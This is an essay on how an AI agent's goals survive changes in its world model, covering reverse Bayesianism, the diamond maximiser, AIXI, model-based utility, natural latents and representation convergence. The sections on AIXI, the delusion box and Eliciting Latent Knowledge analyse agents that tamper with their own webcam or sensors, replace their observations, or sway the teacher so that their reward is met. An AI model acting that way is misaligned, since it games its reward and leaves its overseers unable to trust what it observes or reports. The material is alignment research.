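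An agent whose beliefs and utility function are both built on one ontology might also avoid the crisis altogether, because it might never abandon that ontology. A robot that kept the four-location model could explain the extra step by supposing that its wheels sometimes slip in the middle of the corridor. Its predictions would be worse, but U would still apply, and the robot would still reach the right end by pushing right until its sensor detected the end. A robot that wanted to be at the second location would do worse, because it couldn't represent the difference between B and C.

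### Reverse Bayesianism

De Blanc suggests studying how people deal with the same problem. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. The believer's goals may come to seem obsolete or even meaningless, and the believer has to rebuild them to fit a new view of the world. Decision theorists have mostly studied a milder case, in which a person keeps all the old possibilities and learns of one they had never considered.

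Karni and Vierø call their rule for this case reverse Bayesianism because it scales the old probabilities down in proportion, reversing what ordinary Bayesian updating does when it rules a possibility out. Suppose someone gives two possibilities a probability of 0.5 each, then becomes aware of a third that they consider 20% likely. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If they later rule out the third, ordinary Bayesian updating returns the first two to 0.5 each.

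In this theory, a state specifies what consequence each available act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states, and probability can move from the original four to the five new ones. Adding a third act instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each original state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to. The two halves share the original state's probability, so none of the original probabilities needs to fall.

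Karni and Vierø derive the proportional rule from the assumption that learning about new states should not change a person's preference between two acts that have the same consequences in all of those states. The separate axiom about familiar gambles keeps the utilities of known consequences the same. Neither assumption determines the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, because it doesn't specify where a person's initial probabilities should come from.

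A later generalisation by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allows a discovery to rule out some old states as well as add new ones. That is closer to what happens when a new ontology replaces an old one. In the original framework, though, a discovery can split a state but never a consequence. A dry parcel remains a single outcome with a single utility, so the theory does not cover the parcel with one soaked corner.

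Sometimes a new possibility is a reason to reconsider the old ones. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives an example in which you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with a friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed, and this seems perfectly rational.

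A defender could divide the episode into two stages. You first add the party to the possibilities you consider, keeping the old ratios, and then realise what it implies about the affair. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the stages that would explain the second change. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, prefers to keep the stages separate, to distinguish the effect of becoming aware of something from the effects of new information and further inference. In his example, you have estimated the chances of two horses, Speedy and Steady, when you learn that a third horse, about which you know nothing, is also running. Unless the number of runners affects how well the horses perform, you have no reason to change your view of Speedy's chances relative to Steady's.

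Designers could instead include a possibility called "something else" from the start. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this helps, since a person who can't say what the possibility contains may not be able to make sense of it. De Canson disagrees, arguing in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to such cases. In her view, people who become aware of new possibilities are learning to make finer distinctions within the ones they already had. Even if that works for probabilities, a utility function needs a value for "something else". If the delivery robot's designers set it to 0, the robot's sums would always be defined, but it would treat a parcel that arrived dry but opened as no better than one that never arrived.

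### The landlord, the tenant and the coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a more basic problem for reverse Bayesianism. You are staying at a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realise there might be another tenant. The natural response is to lower Bob and the landlord equally, perhaps to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

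Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads a probability of 0.5 and the lion 0.5. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's, which might leave the lion at 0.4 and Stonehenge at 0.1.

The two cases have the same form. Each starts with two possibilities at 0.5, one of which can be described in two ways that seem equivalent. Each then adds a new possibility that fits only the broader description. Yet the landlord's probability should fall and the probability of heads should not. If reverse Bayesianism applied to every proposition you had already considered, it would give the wrong answer in both cases. In the landlord case, "Bob" and "a tenant" start out equally likely, so they would have to stay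 that way, and the other tenant would get a probability of zero. Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both cases.

Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't conscious of. For example, you would be less surprised to hear of another tenant in a flat if it looked like communal accommodation than if you knew it well. Bradley doubts that such dispositions can justify a belief. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q", but that wouldn't make it reasonable to be 50% confident that quetzals can fly.

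Bradley nevertheless calls Mahtani's objection to reverse Bayesianism "completely sound". He replies that people must first decide which new possibility corresponds to which old one, and then keep the ratios. In the flat, the old possibility "a tenant" corresponds to Bob, and the other tenant is an addition. With the coin, the old possibility "tails" corresponds to the lion and Stonehenge together, because the discovery splits it in two. Reverse Bayesianism contradicts itself only if one uses both correspondences at once.

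Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, develops this into a two-stage formal model that first matches old propositions with new ones and then assigns probabilities. In this model, people can choose the match, though Roussos argues that they should choose conservatively and keep any earlier reasoning that the discovery hasn't disturbed. Bradley acknowledges that the theory still needs a fuller account of why one match is better than another. Pettigrew considers whether the usual arguments about how to respond to new evidence could also provide a rule for new awareness, and finds that arguments that lead to the same conclusion about evidence no longer do so for new awareness.

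Matching old possibilities with new ones is very close to choosing φ, and it affects utilities as well as probabilities. If the robot wanted to be at the second location and C is an addition to the corridor, its old utility function doesn't determine C's utility. If C is instead part of what the robot used to treat as the second location, C has a utility of 1. De Blanc's map, which divides C between two old locations, gives it a utility of 0.503.

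## A diamond-making agent that discovers nuclear physics

De Blanc's map applies once an agent has given up its old model. Designers could instead prevent the agent from ever giving up that model, define U independently of any model, or supply a procedure for finding what the agent values in whatever model it currently has. A thought experiment about diamonds lets us compare these three options.

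The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Computing power is no obstacle, so the program doesn't have to be practical. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, unlike most things people value. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. (The page at first said three, until a reader corrected it. Carbon atoms bonded to three others make graphite, so an agent that faithfully maximised the original formula would have filled the universe with pencil lead.)

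Even if the designers have the right number, they must still connect the definition to the agent's model, which is the ontology identification problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky started, describes two ways this can go wrong. The designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they may know but have no idea how the agent's model represents it.

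### An agent that can only believe in classical atoms

Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their world model represents each atom as a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. U counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens. To ensure that U always applies, the designers let the agent consider only universes made of such atoms. The agent can still learn which of these universes it lives in, favouring the simplest one that fits its observations.

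For the sake of argument, Arbital assumes that the design's simulated physics reproduces everything the designers have ever observed, and that the agent knows how to convert simulated light striking its webcam into the data it would receive.

Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. Classical atoms don't behave this way, but a universe of classical atoms could contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives. This seems absurd to us, but the agent accepts it because it is the simplest explanation the agent can consider.

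The agent can still predict the experiments as well as a physicist could, because the imaginary computer simulates the right physics. De Blanc's objection that an agent with a fixed ontology would not be very powerful therefore doesn't apply when computing power is unlimited. But U no longer counts the coal and diamonds around the agent. On the agent's theory, they are data in the computer's memory, and U counts only the classical carbon atoms in the universe outside. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no direct reason to turn coal into diamonds.

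Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about "fundamental" carbon, meaning carbon that isn't made of anything smaller. This description can be taken literally, because an agent that gives quantum physics no probability makes the same choices as one that accepts quantum physics but assigns a utility of 0 to everything that could happen in a quantum universe. Suppose the second agent gives quantum physics a probability of 0.999999, and that in a classical universe one plan would produce 500 diamonds on average and another would produce 200. The first agent scores the plans at 500 and 200, while the second scores them at 0.0005 and 0.0002. Both agents rank every pair of plans the same way, so nobody could tell from their choices which of them had the physics wrong.

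Like a corridor robot that kept its four-location model, the classical agent never has an ontological crisis. Its representation is frozen, so its formula stays exactly as the designers wrote it, but the agent no longer pursues the diamonds they meant.

Designers today could avoid this particular mistake by building the agent's hypotheses out of quantum fields. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. Arbital recommends a design that doesn't depend on having the final physics. Designers who do assume they have the final physics should at least record that assumption.

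### An agent that values its own input

The classical agent is a restricted version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a rational agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its observations. It discards the programs that don't fit its history and weights each of the others by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. A program thus counts about a thousand times as much as one ten bits longer. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but versions with limits on the programs' length and running time are computable.

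AIXI's utility function U is a reward that arrives as part of its input. As de Blanc noted of such goals, no discovery in physics could leave U undefined, but the goal is then about the input. If U rewards pictures of diamonds, AIXI can be expected, according to Arbital, to seize control of its webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds. The designers can't easily make U refer to the diamonds themselves, because they can interpret only the output of AIXI's programs, which is a prediction of what the webcam will send. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program makes good predictions by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and then gets a reason to predict the webcam data. To count diamonds, U would have to locate that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had worked out how many diamonds there are.

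Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* sets out an argument by Ring and Orseau, who formalise the webcam problem as a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1, the agent earns r on average by honest work, and it thinks the box exists with probability p. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), since the agent might earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. If the box exists, the agent can investigate until p passes that threshold.

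A similar problem could arise with trained systems. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine developers who train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information showing that the footage is false, but the search evaluates only the footage.

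### An agent that looks for diamonds in its current model

Hibbard's solution is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then computes utility from the state of that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the most probable model given that history, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The designers can't write u_q in advance, because they don't know what q will be. Instead they write a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and a program that matches it to some part of q. If the agent revises q, the program can run again.

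Hibbard tests this on an environment with three hidden switches, each on or off. The agent's two readings normally show the states of two of the switches, and it earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the state of the third. It can also overwrite both readings, which gives it a delusion box. The readings usually repeat a sequence of seven patterns. Two switches have only four combined states, too few to track a position in that sequence, so the agent can infer that there must be a third. The designers' specification, "the environment variable that is not observed", then matches the switch the agent has added to its model.

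The agent does not overwrite its readings. At each step the environment has a 1% chance of departing from the sequence, so an agent that overwrote its readings would gradually lose track of the third switch, and its guesses would become no better than chance. In Hibbard's other example, the agent averages 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it doesn't. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't amount to a general proof. The result also depends on the environment being somewhat unpredictable, because in a fully predictable one, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by deluding itself.

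This u still assigns a number to every history of actions and observations, as an input-based utility function does, but the number depends on what the agent infers from the whole history. If the agent remembers placing a photograph of a diamond in front of its webcam, the image that follows is evidence of a photograph, so it adds no utility. A utility function over input can therefore be about the outside world if it includes a rule for inferring what caused the input.

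The rule can fail. If the agent discovered a fourth switch that it also couldn't observe, the specification would match two things. If it found no unobserved switch, the specification would match nothing, and Hibbard says the agent would then fail or keep searching. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes an agent whose goal is to find someone's sister when there is no sister. No translation method can help there, and Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems that need different solutions.

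### Descriptions and labelled examples

Arbital suggests specifying diamond by its structure. The program would search the agent's model for things made of six smaller things of one kind, near six each of two other kinds, and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. These would be carbon atoms, and the smaller things would be their electrons, protons and neutrons. The designers wouldn't need to know in advance that diamond will be category 803,844 in the model, but they would need to know how to read the model's categories.

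AIXI's programs are too varied for that, so Arbital proposes restricting the agent to a more readable language, for instance one that describes objects and their causes. Such a language can still represent any environment. But a model written in it might make its predictions by simulating an unreadable program, as the classical agent's model did when it simulated quantum physics.

The method works best if agents that predict well tend to have a category for diamond anyway. A commenter on the 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects an AI's ontology to noticeably match ours in matters purely about predicting the natural world. Diamond is a favourable case because it is defined only by its physical structure.

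Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a much smaller test. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Imaginary scientists who don't know the rules receive reports from two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and notice that the second often fires 100 steps after the first. The cause is a glider, a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The rules are only about cells, so a program that simulated the grid perfectly might have no category for gliders. A method that started from the scientists' idea of "whatever travels between the sensors" and found gliders in the simulation would solve a small version of the diamond maximiser's problem.

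Labelled examples could replace the description. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a teacher who shows an AI strawberries and other objects through a webcam. The teacher wants the AI to learn that a strawberry is the kind of thing that causes these images, not a pattern of pixels. A diamond-making agent could similarly keep the same labelled pictures of diamonds each time its model of physics changed, and use the new model to work out again what causes them. Before the agent discovered nuclei, the cause would be a lattice of type-6 atoms, and afterwards it would be a lattice of nuclei with six protons each.

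However, a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and the person who chose the stone. The examples fit "diamonds" and "things the teacher calls diamonds" equally well, and an agent with the second goal could succeed by influencing the teacher. Arbital also describes another problem, which it credits to Christiano. If the agent expected distant superintelligences to simulate many agents like it, it might conclude that its data most probably came from a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation could then choose what the agent's goal referred to.

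Running the matching program repeatedly creates another risk, because the agent's actions affect what it learns and therefore what the program finds. If the agent scored the future by whatever the program would later match to "diamond", it might look for evidence that made the program choose something more plentiful. It would then be like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent. Arbital therefore calls for a proof that the agent would treat the boundaries of "diamond" as a historical fact that its actions can't change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses the related problem of an agent whose utility function becomes inconsistent with its definition.

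### The model changes long before the physics

A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms. With unlimited computing power, an agent could give each atom its own token and a list of neighbours, but a real agent wouldn't have enough memory. It would instead store something like "one-carat diamond, two flaws" and consider individual atoms only when it needed to. Arbital compares this to thinking about an aeroplane's wings when doing aerodynamics and about its atoms when doing chemistry.

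Suppose an agent started with a token for every atom in a small crystal and later found this more compact description. It would have learned nothing new about diamonds. But if U counted type-6 tokens, the crystal's utility would drop to zero, because the new description contains none. Arbital predicts that changes like this will happen much earlier than discoveries in physics, because an agent that is still learning can often find more efficient ways to store what it already knows. Even a designer who was sure that physics was complete would face this problem.

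The matching program would therefore have to recognise diamonds at several levels of detail and avoid counting the same stone twice. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a formal account of how to assign probabilities in models with several levels, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. However, programmers may be able to adjust the goal by hand if the agent's representation changes slowly, or if each update comes with a rule that relates the new format to the old one. Pärnpuu pointed out in 2016 that the problem had not yet arisen in practice because programmers still controlled how representations changed.

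### Whether carbon-14 counts

Even a perfect matching program may have to decide something that the old goal left open. Most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has two extra neutrons, which make it heavier without changing the chemical bonds it forms. Designers who knew nothing of neutrons might have identified carbon by both its weight and its bonds, without imagining that an atom could fit one description but not the other. The two descriptions of the corridor robot's goal conflicted in the same way.

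Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows carbon atoms with any number of neutrons. Arbital's structural description requires six of each particle, so it excludes carbon with any other number of neutrons, apparently by accident. Both come from people who knew about isotopes and were trying to describe the same substance.

The choice would affect what the agent does. Carbon-14 is so rare in nature that excluding it would hardly matter, but the structural description also excludes carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. If an atom counts only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, the chance that an atom inside a natural diamond counts is about 0.989⁵, or 95%. The agent would have a reason to take natural diamonds apart and rebuild them without the carbon-13. Under Yudkowsky's definition it would leave them alone. (It would probably still avoid making carbon-14, because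 Yudkowsky's utility function counts how long atoms stay in diamond, and half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. That preference comes from a belief about decay and not from the translation.)

Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People formed the concept of a person around whole human beings, and then learned that minds consist of parts, some of which chimpanzees share. We could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. Similarly, knowing how many neutrons an atom has doesn't settle whether the agent should value it.

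The LessWrong discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* concerns whether an algorithm could extend a human concept beyond a finite, narrow set of examples with guaranteed safety. One disputed assumption is that the concept has a true boundary to find. If a goal was written before anyone knew of neutrons, its concept of diamond probably has no true boundary that settles whether carbon-14 counts.

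### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for such cases. If something we value turns out to be made of something else, we should start by valuing that something else in the same way. Its example is people who value warmth in the outside world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they treat the moving particles as the heat they always valued, rather than conclude that heat doesn't exist and that nothing in the universe is worth having. By the same rule, the diamond-making agent should value a nucleus with six protons and its electrons as it valued a type-6 atom.

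This is a recommendation about what to value, not a prediction. According to the article, someone who stops valuing warmth and someone who values moving particles can both be consistent, and neither would want to become the other. The article's arguments are for people who haven't yet made up their minds, but the classical diamond maximiser's U already gives no value to anything except fundamental carbon. Designers who want their agent to follow the default must therefore build it in from the start.

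The default also gives no clear answer when one valued thing turns out to be two. The article gives the example of people who had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth. After learning that the two are physically different, they might keep valuing both, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. An agent that learns about isotopes faces the same choice.

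People can also return to the feelings they had before they adopted a theory. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had come to value the fluid. When science disproved caloric, they could go back to their earlier feelings about warmth instead of looking for the most similar fluid. A diamond maximiser whose designers gave it only a formula has no earlier values to return to, so it would need some other record of what the designers meant, such as the labelled pictures, or a way to ask them.

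### Asking the programmers

The agent could ask its programmers to settle the carbon-14 question. Arbital describes this as better than having the agent maximise an average over the possible meanings, especially if those meanings would lead to different plans. But to do this, the agent needs to know what a programmer is. If the designers defined programmers as beings made of classical carbon atoms, the agent will find no programmers to ask once it discovers quantum fields.

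A commenter on the Arbital article objects that this difficulty arises only for designers who specify goals in an unpromising way. The commenter says the serious proposals are indirect specifications, which define what the agent should do in terms of its perceptions and leave it to learn what the words refer to, rather than pointing to a programmer, or anything else, in a fixed ontology. The method that taught the agent what a programmer is under the old physics can teach it again under the new. But the commenter thinks a separate step probably won't be needed, because the agent's beliefs about what "programmer" refers to will change along with its beliefs about physics, just as a person who learns about quarks still knows who their colleagues are.

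In a follow-up six months later, the commenter still considers this a serious concern and reports that Bostrom seems to have reached it independently. On this view, diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees would be a dead end for more complicated goals. In a signed comment on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano doubts that the diamond problem is much easier than the one people care about.

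The objection is convincing against the classical agent, which fails entirely because its definition is tied to one kind of atom. It is weaker against the other difficulties. A method that learns from perceptions can learn the wrong thing from the start, such as "pictures of diamonds", and reapplying the method after a change in physics would preserve the mistake. The commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the outside world seems to be a real problem, but finds ontology identification a strange way to describe it.

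Indirect specification helps the agent because it can ask people who understand isotopes whether carbon-14 should count. But if the designers had never heard of neutrons when they asked for diamonds, they hadn't already decided this, so the answer would be a new decision.

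## Temperature before and after a change of physics

After the discovery of neutrons, "carbon" could mean several things to the diamond-making agent. Some quantities keep their meaning much better when physics changes. Suppose designers tell an agent to keep a room at 21 °C, and its world model represents the air as tiny balls that obey Newton's laws. In this model, temperature is proportional to the balls' average energy of motion. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which a particle doesn't have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time. Physicists made this change in the 1920s and kept using the same thermometers. If designers knew why temperature kept its meaning, they might be able to choose other goals that would keep theirs.

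### Goals about hidden variables

The agent infers the temperature of the whole room from thermometer readings. This makes the temperature a latent variable, a quantity that appears in a model but not in the data. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values are mostly about latent variables too. For example, people care about trees, cars and other people, which they have to infer from the light their eyes detect.

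People also care about how these things actually are, not just about their own estimates of them. Suppose an AI tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People will give a low rank to a world whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they may miss a massacre that never reached the news. The AI might conclude that people want massacres to stay out of the news.

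To do better, the AI has to work out what a latent variable refers to, and some refer to nothing. A person might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just want to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help. Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. An AI that uses the person's own model may make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person's utility function depends on. The agent in the room faces the same choice. It can keep the classical model and predict less accurately, or adopt a model with no little balls whose energy it could average.

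Some latent variables do seem to correspond to something in the world. Examining one tree tells you a lot about other trees, and John Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he proposes that many kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same concepts, that these concepts summarise the information that remains relevant far away, and that people mostly use them. His evidence is that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are far too many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples for a baby to find the right one by elimination, so the baby must already have something close to the concept.

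### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which a latent variable in one model must be a function of the latent variables in another. They imagine two agents with different models of the same environment, but the models could also belong to one agent before and after it changes its theory of physics.

The conditions concern two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, that both models make predictions about. In Wentworth and Lorell's own gas example, these are the detailed physical states of two separate chunks of gas. Classical and quantum physics describe such states differently, so it is safer here to let X₁ be a long series of thermometer readings from the left side of the room and X₂ a series from the right. Λ is a latent variable, such as the temperature. It mediates between the two sides if

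P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This means the sides are independent given Λ. You can use the readings on the left to predict those on the right, but once you know the temperature, the left readings no longer improve the prediction.

The other condition is redundancy, which requires that either side be enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin that has landed out of sight has one bit of entropy. If ε is zero, each side determines Λ exactly. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

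Each part has to be large enough to determine Λ by itself. If you estimated the temperature of a gas from one molecule's kinetic energy, you would typically be off by about 80%. With 100 molecules the error falls to 8%, which is still about 24 degrees at room temperature. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, enough to reduce the error to one or two millionths of a degree. Wentworth and Lorell therefore advise grouping small parts into large ones. They would treat 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate parts.

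### When the new model must contain the old quantity

Suppose that one latent variable, Λ, mediates between the two sides, and that another, Λ′, is redundant across them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ then determines Λ′, apart from a limited amount of uncertainty:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ εₘ + 2εᵣ

Here εᵣ is the error in the redundancy condition, and εₘ is the error in the mediation condition. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities and those that exact independence would give. De Blanc used the same measure to compare two models of a corridor.

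The proof is short when both errors are zero. The readings on the left determine Λ′, and so do the readings on the right. Given Λ, the two sides are independent, so the value of Λ′ computed from the left is independent of the value computed from the right. But these values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Λ determines Λ′.

For the agent in the room, Λ′ is the temperature in its classical model, and Λ is whatever its new model uses to explain why the two sides of the room have similar readings. Λ could be a quantum state or something that no physicist has thought of yet. Under three assumptions, the old temperature must be a function of Λ, and the agent's utility function still has a value in the new model:

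- Both models give the same probabilities for the readings, though they may disagree about anything else.
- The new model's latent variables account for the whole connection between the two sides.
- Either side's readings are enough to work out the old temperature.

A second theorem covers the converse. If the old latent variable mediates, it is guaranteed to translate into every possible new model only if it is redundant. A new model could use the readings on the left as its latent variable, since these trivially account for everything the two sides share. To translate into that model, the old variable would have to be a function of those readings. The same argument applies to the readings on the right. A quantity that isn't redundant may still translate into a particular new model.

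The variable a goal depends on need not be a full natural latent. Suppose the utility function depends only on the temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree. This rounded temperature doesn't mediate between the two sides, because they also share information about the next decimal place. But the theorem requires only redundancy, and the rounded temperature is redundant unless the true temperature is very close to a rounding boundary.

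In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, Carol considers every possible bias equally likely and flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often. The batches are independent given the bias, so εₘ is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about Λ′. The bias therefore determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. A physicist might replace the bias with the position of a lump of lead inside the coin. If the physicist's model makes the same predictions and accounts for everything the two batches share, it must determine that majority just as well.

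### A diamond that never cools down

In classical physics, temperature is both a measure of the average energy of atoms' motion and the quantity that becomes equal when objects are left in contact. In quantum mechanics, these descriptions no longer match the same quantity, because atoms keep moving even at absolute zero. In a diamond at 21 °C, the carbon atoms have about as much energy of motion as classical physics would give them at more than 500 °C.

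Suppose the room contains a diamond and the agent translates its goal as "keep the average energy of motion at the classical value for 21 °C". It will treat the diamond as dangerously hot, and no amount of cooling will bring the diamond down to the target. The theorem leads to a better translation because it matches the two models through their predictions about thermometers. Once the room has settled, a thermometer touching the diamond gives the same reading as one in the air, so an agent using this translation can leave the diamond alone.

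The carbon-14 question was harder because the designers' evidence didn't favour either description of carbon. Even for temperature, the theorem identifies what the thermometers have in common, so designers who cared about energy of motion would not get what they wanted.

### When the predictions only nearly agree

An agent that has just changed its physics will rarely make exactly the same predictions as before, even about thermometers. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, argues that approximately equal predictions aren't enough to guarantee similar natural latents. For example, Alice and Bob might each have a model of the same two records, both a million random bits long. Alice is almost certain that one record is a copy of the other, and thinks there is only a 2⁻⁵⁰ probability that they are unrelated. Bob's probabilities are the other way round. The divergence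 between their predictions is at most about 50 bits, tiny compared with a million. But the natural latent in Alice's model is the entire million-bit text, while Bob's model hardly needs a latent variable because he is almost certain that the records are unrelated.

This isn't always a fault. A short report of a decisive experiment can contain 50 bits of evidence, and such a report should sometimes change which concepts a scientist uses. But for an agent with a goal, it means a small change in predictions could remove the quantity the goal is about.

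*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial solution. It considers a weighted average of several models' predictions. If a latent variable stays approximately natural for the average as the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model. The post's example is a set of models of share prices. If one of them outputs random numbers, "market conditions" stops being approximately natural when that model gets more weight. Before giving up classical physics, the agent in the room could check whether temperature stays natural for every mixture of classical and quantum predictions, but it couldn't run this check on a theory it hadn't thought of.

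### Happiness and persons

Temperature is a favourable case. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that physicists can define mass and pressure cleanly without a general theory of concepts, but that "water bottle" and "sunglasses" probably need one. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticises the work on natural latents for using too few examples and too much hand-waving to connect them to the mathematics.

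Happiness is much harder to recover from separate parts. As *The Pointers Problem Distilled* notes, it depends on a person's inner experience, which nobody else can observe. Suppose you think a friend is equally likely to be happy or unhappy, so you have one bit of uncertainty. You could guess correctly 89% of the time from your friend's face alone or from their voice alone, so each leaves you with half a bit of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that a new model will determine your friend's happiness to within 2 × 0.5 = 1 bit, which is no guarantee, because you started with one bit of uncertainty. Watching for longer may not help, since someone hiding their unhappiness can control both their face and their voice for years.

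"Person" may meet the conditions only in familiar surroundings. In humans, language, long-term memory and the capacity to suffer usually occur together, so any of them is good evidence of the others. But the chimpanzee in Arbital's example, or a mind that engineers build, may have some of these traits without the others, and then the theorem does not guarantee that "person" will carry over to a new model.

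### What separately trained networks have in common

The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. A model could contain the temperature in a scrambled form. Wentworth acknowledges in the AXRP interview that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally. Experiments on neural networks provide some evidence about whether real models scramble information this way.

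A trained network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that different networks converge on the same representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some train on images and others on text. To test this, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten items with the most similar embeddings in each model, then measured how much the lists overlapped. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

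Larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because their embeddings contain more numbers and they have more layers to choose the best match from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the pictures and captions to measure how similar unrelated embeddings look. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and the overlap between lists of neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart they are, and they regard this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

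Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 items are too few to test fine distinctions. If a collection contains only a few cars, both models will list those cars as neighbours, even if one groups cars by pose and the other by make. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items, where chance would give about 0.01, to 0.008 with 15 million items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between vision and language remained stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

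In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) replied to both criticisms. They attribute the falling overlap at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection lie within a shorter distance. They also show that correcting the best match over all layers for chance can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's features alone. They consider the question of overall convergence open. The scale effect doesn't explain why overlap fell so much more between vision and language models than between models of the same kind. A goal that depends on fine distinctions therefore still looks less likely to carry over between a vision model and a language model than one that depends on broad categories.

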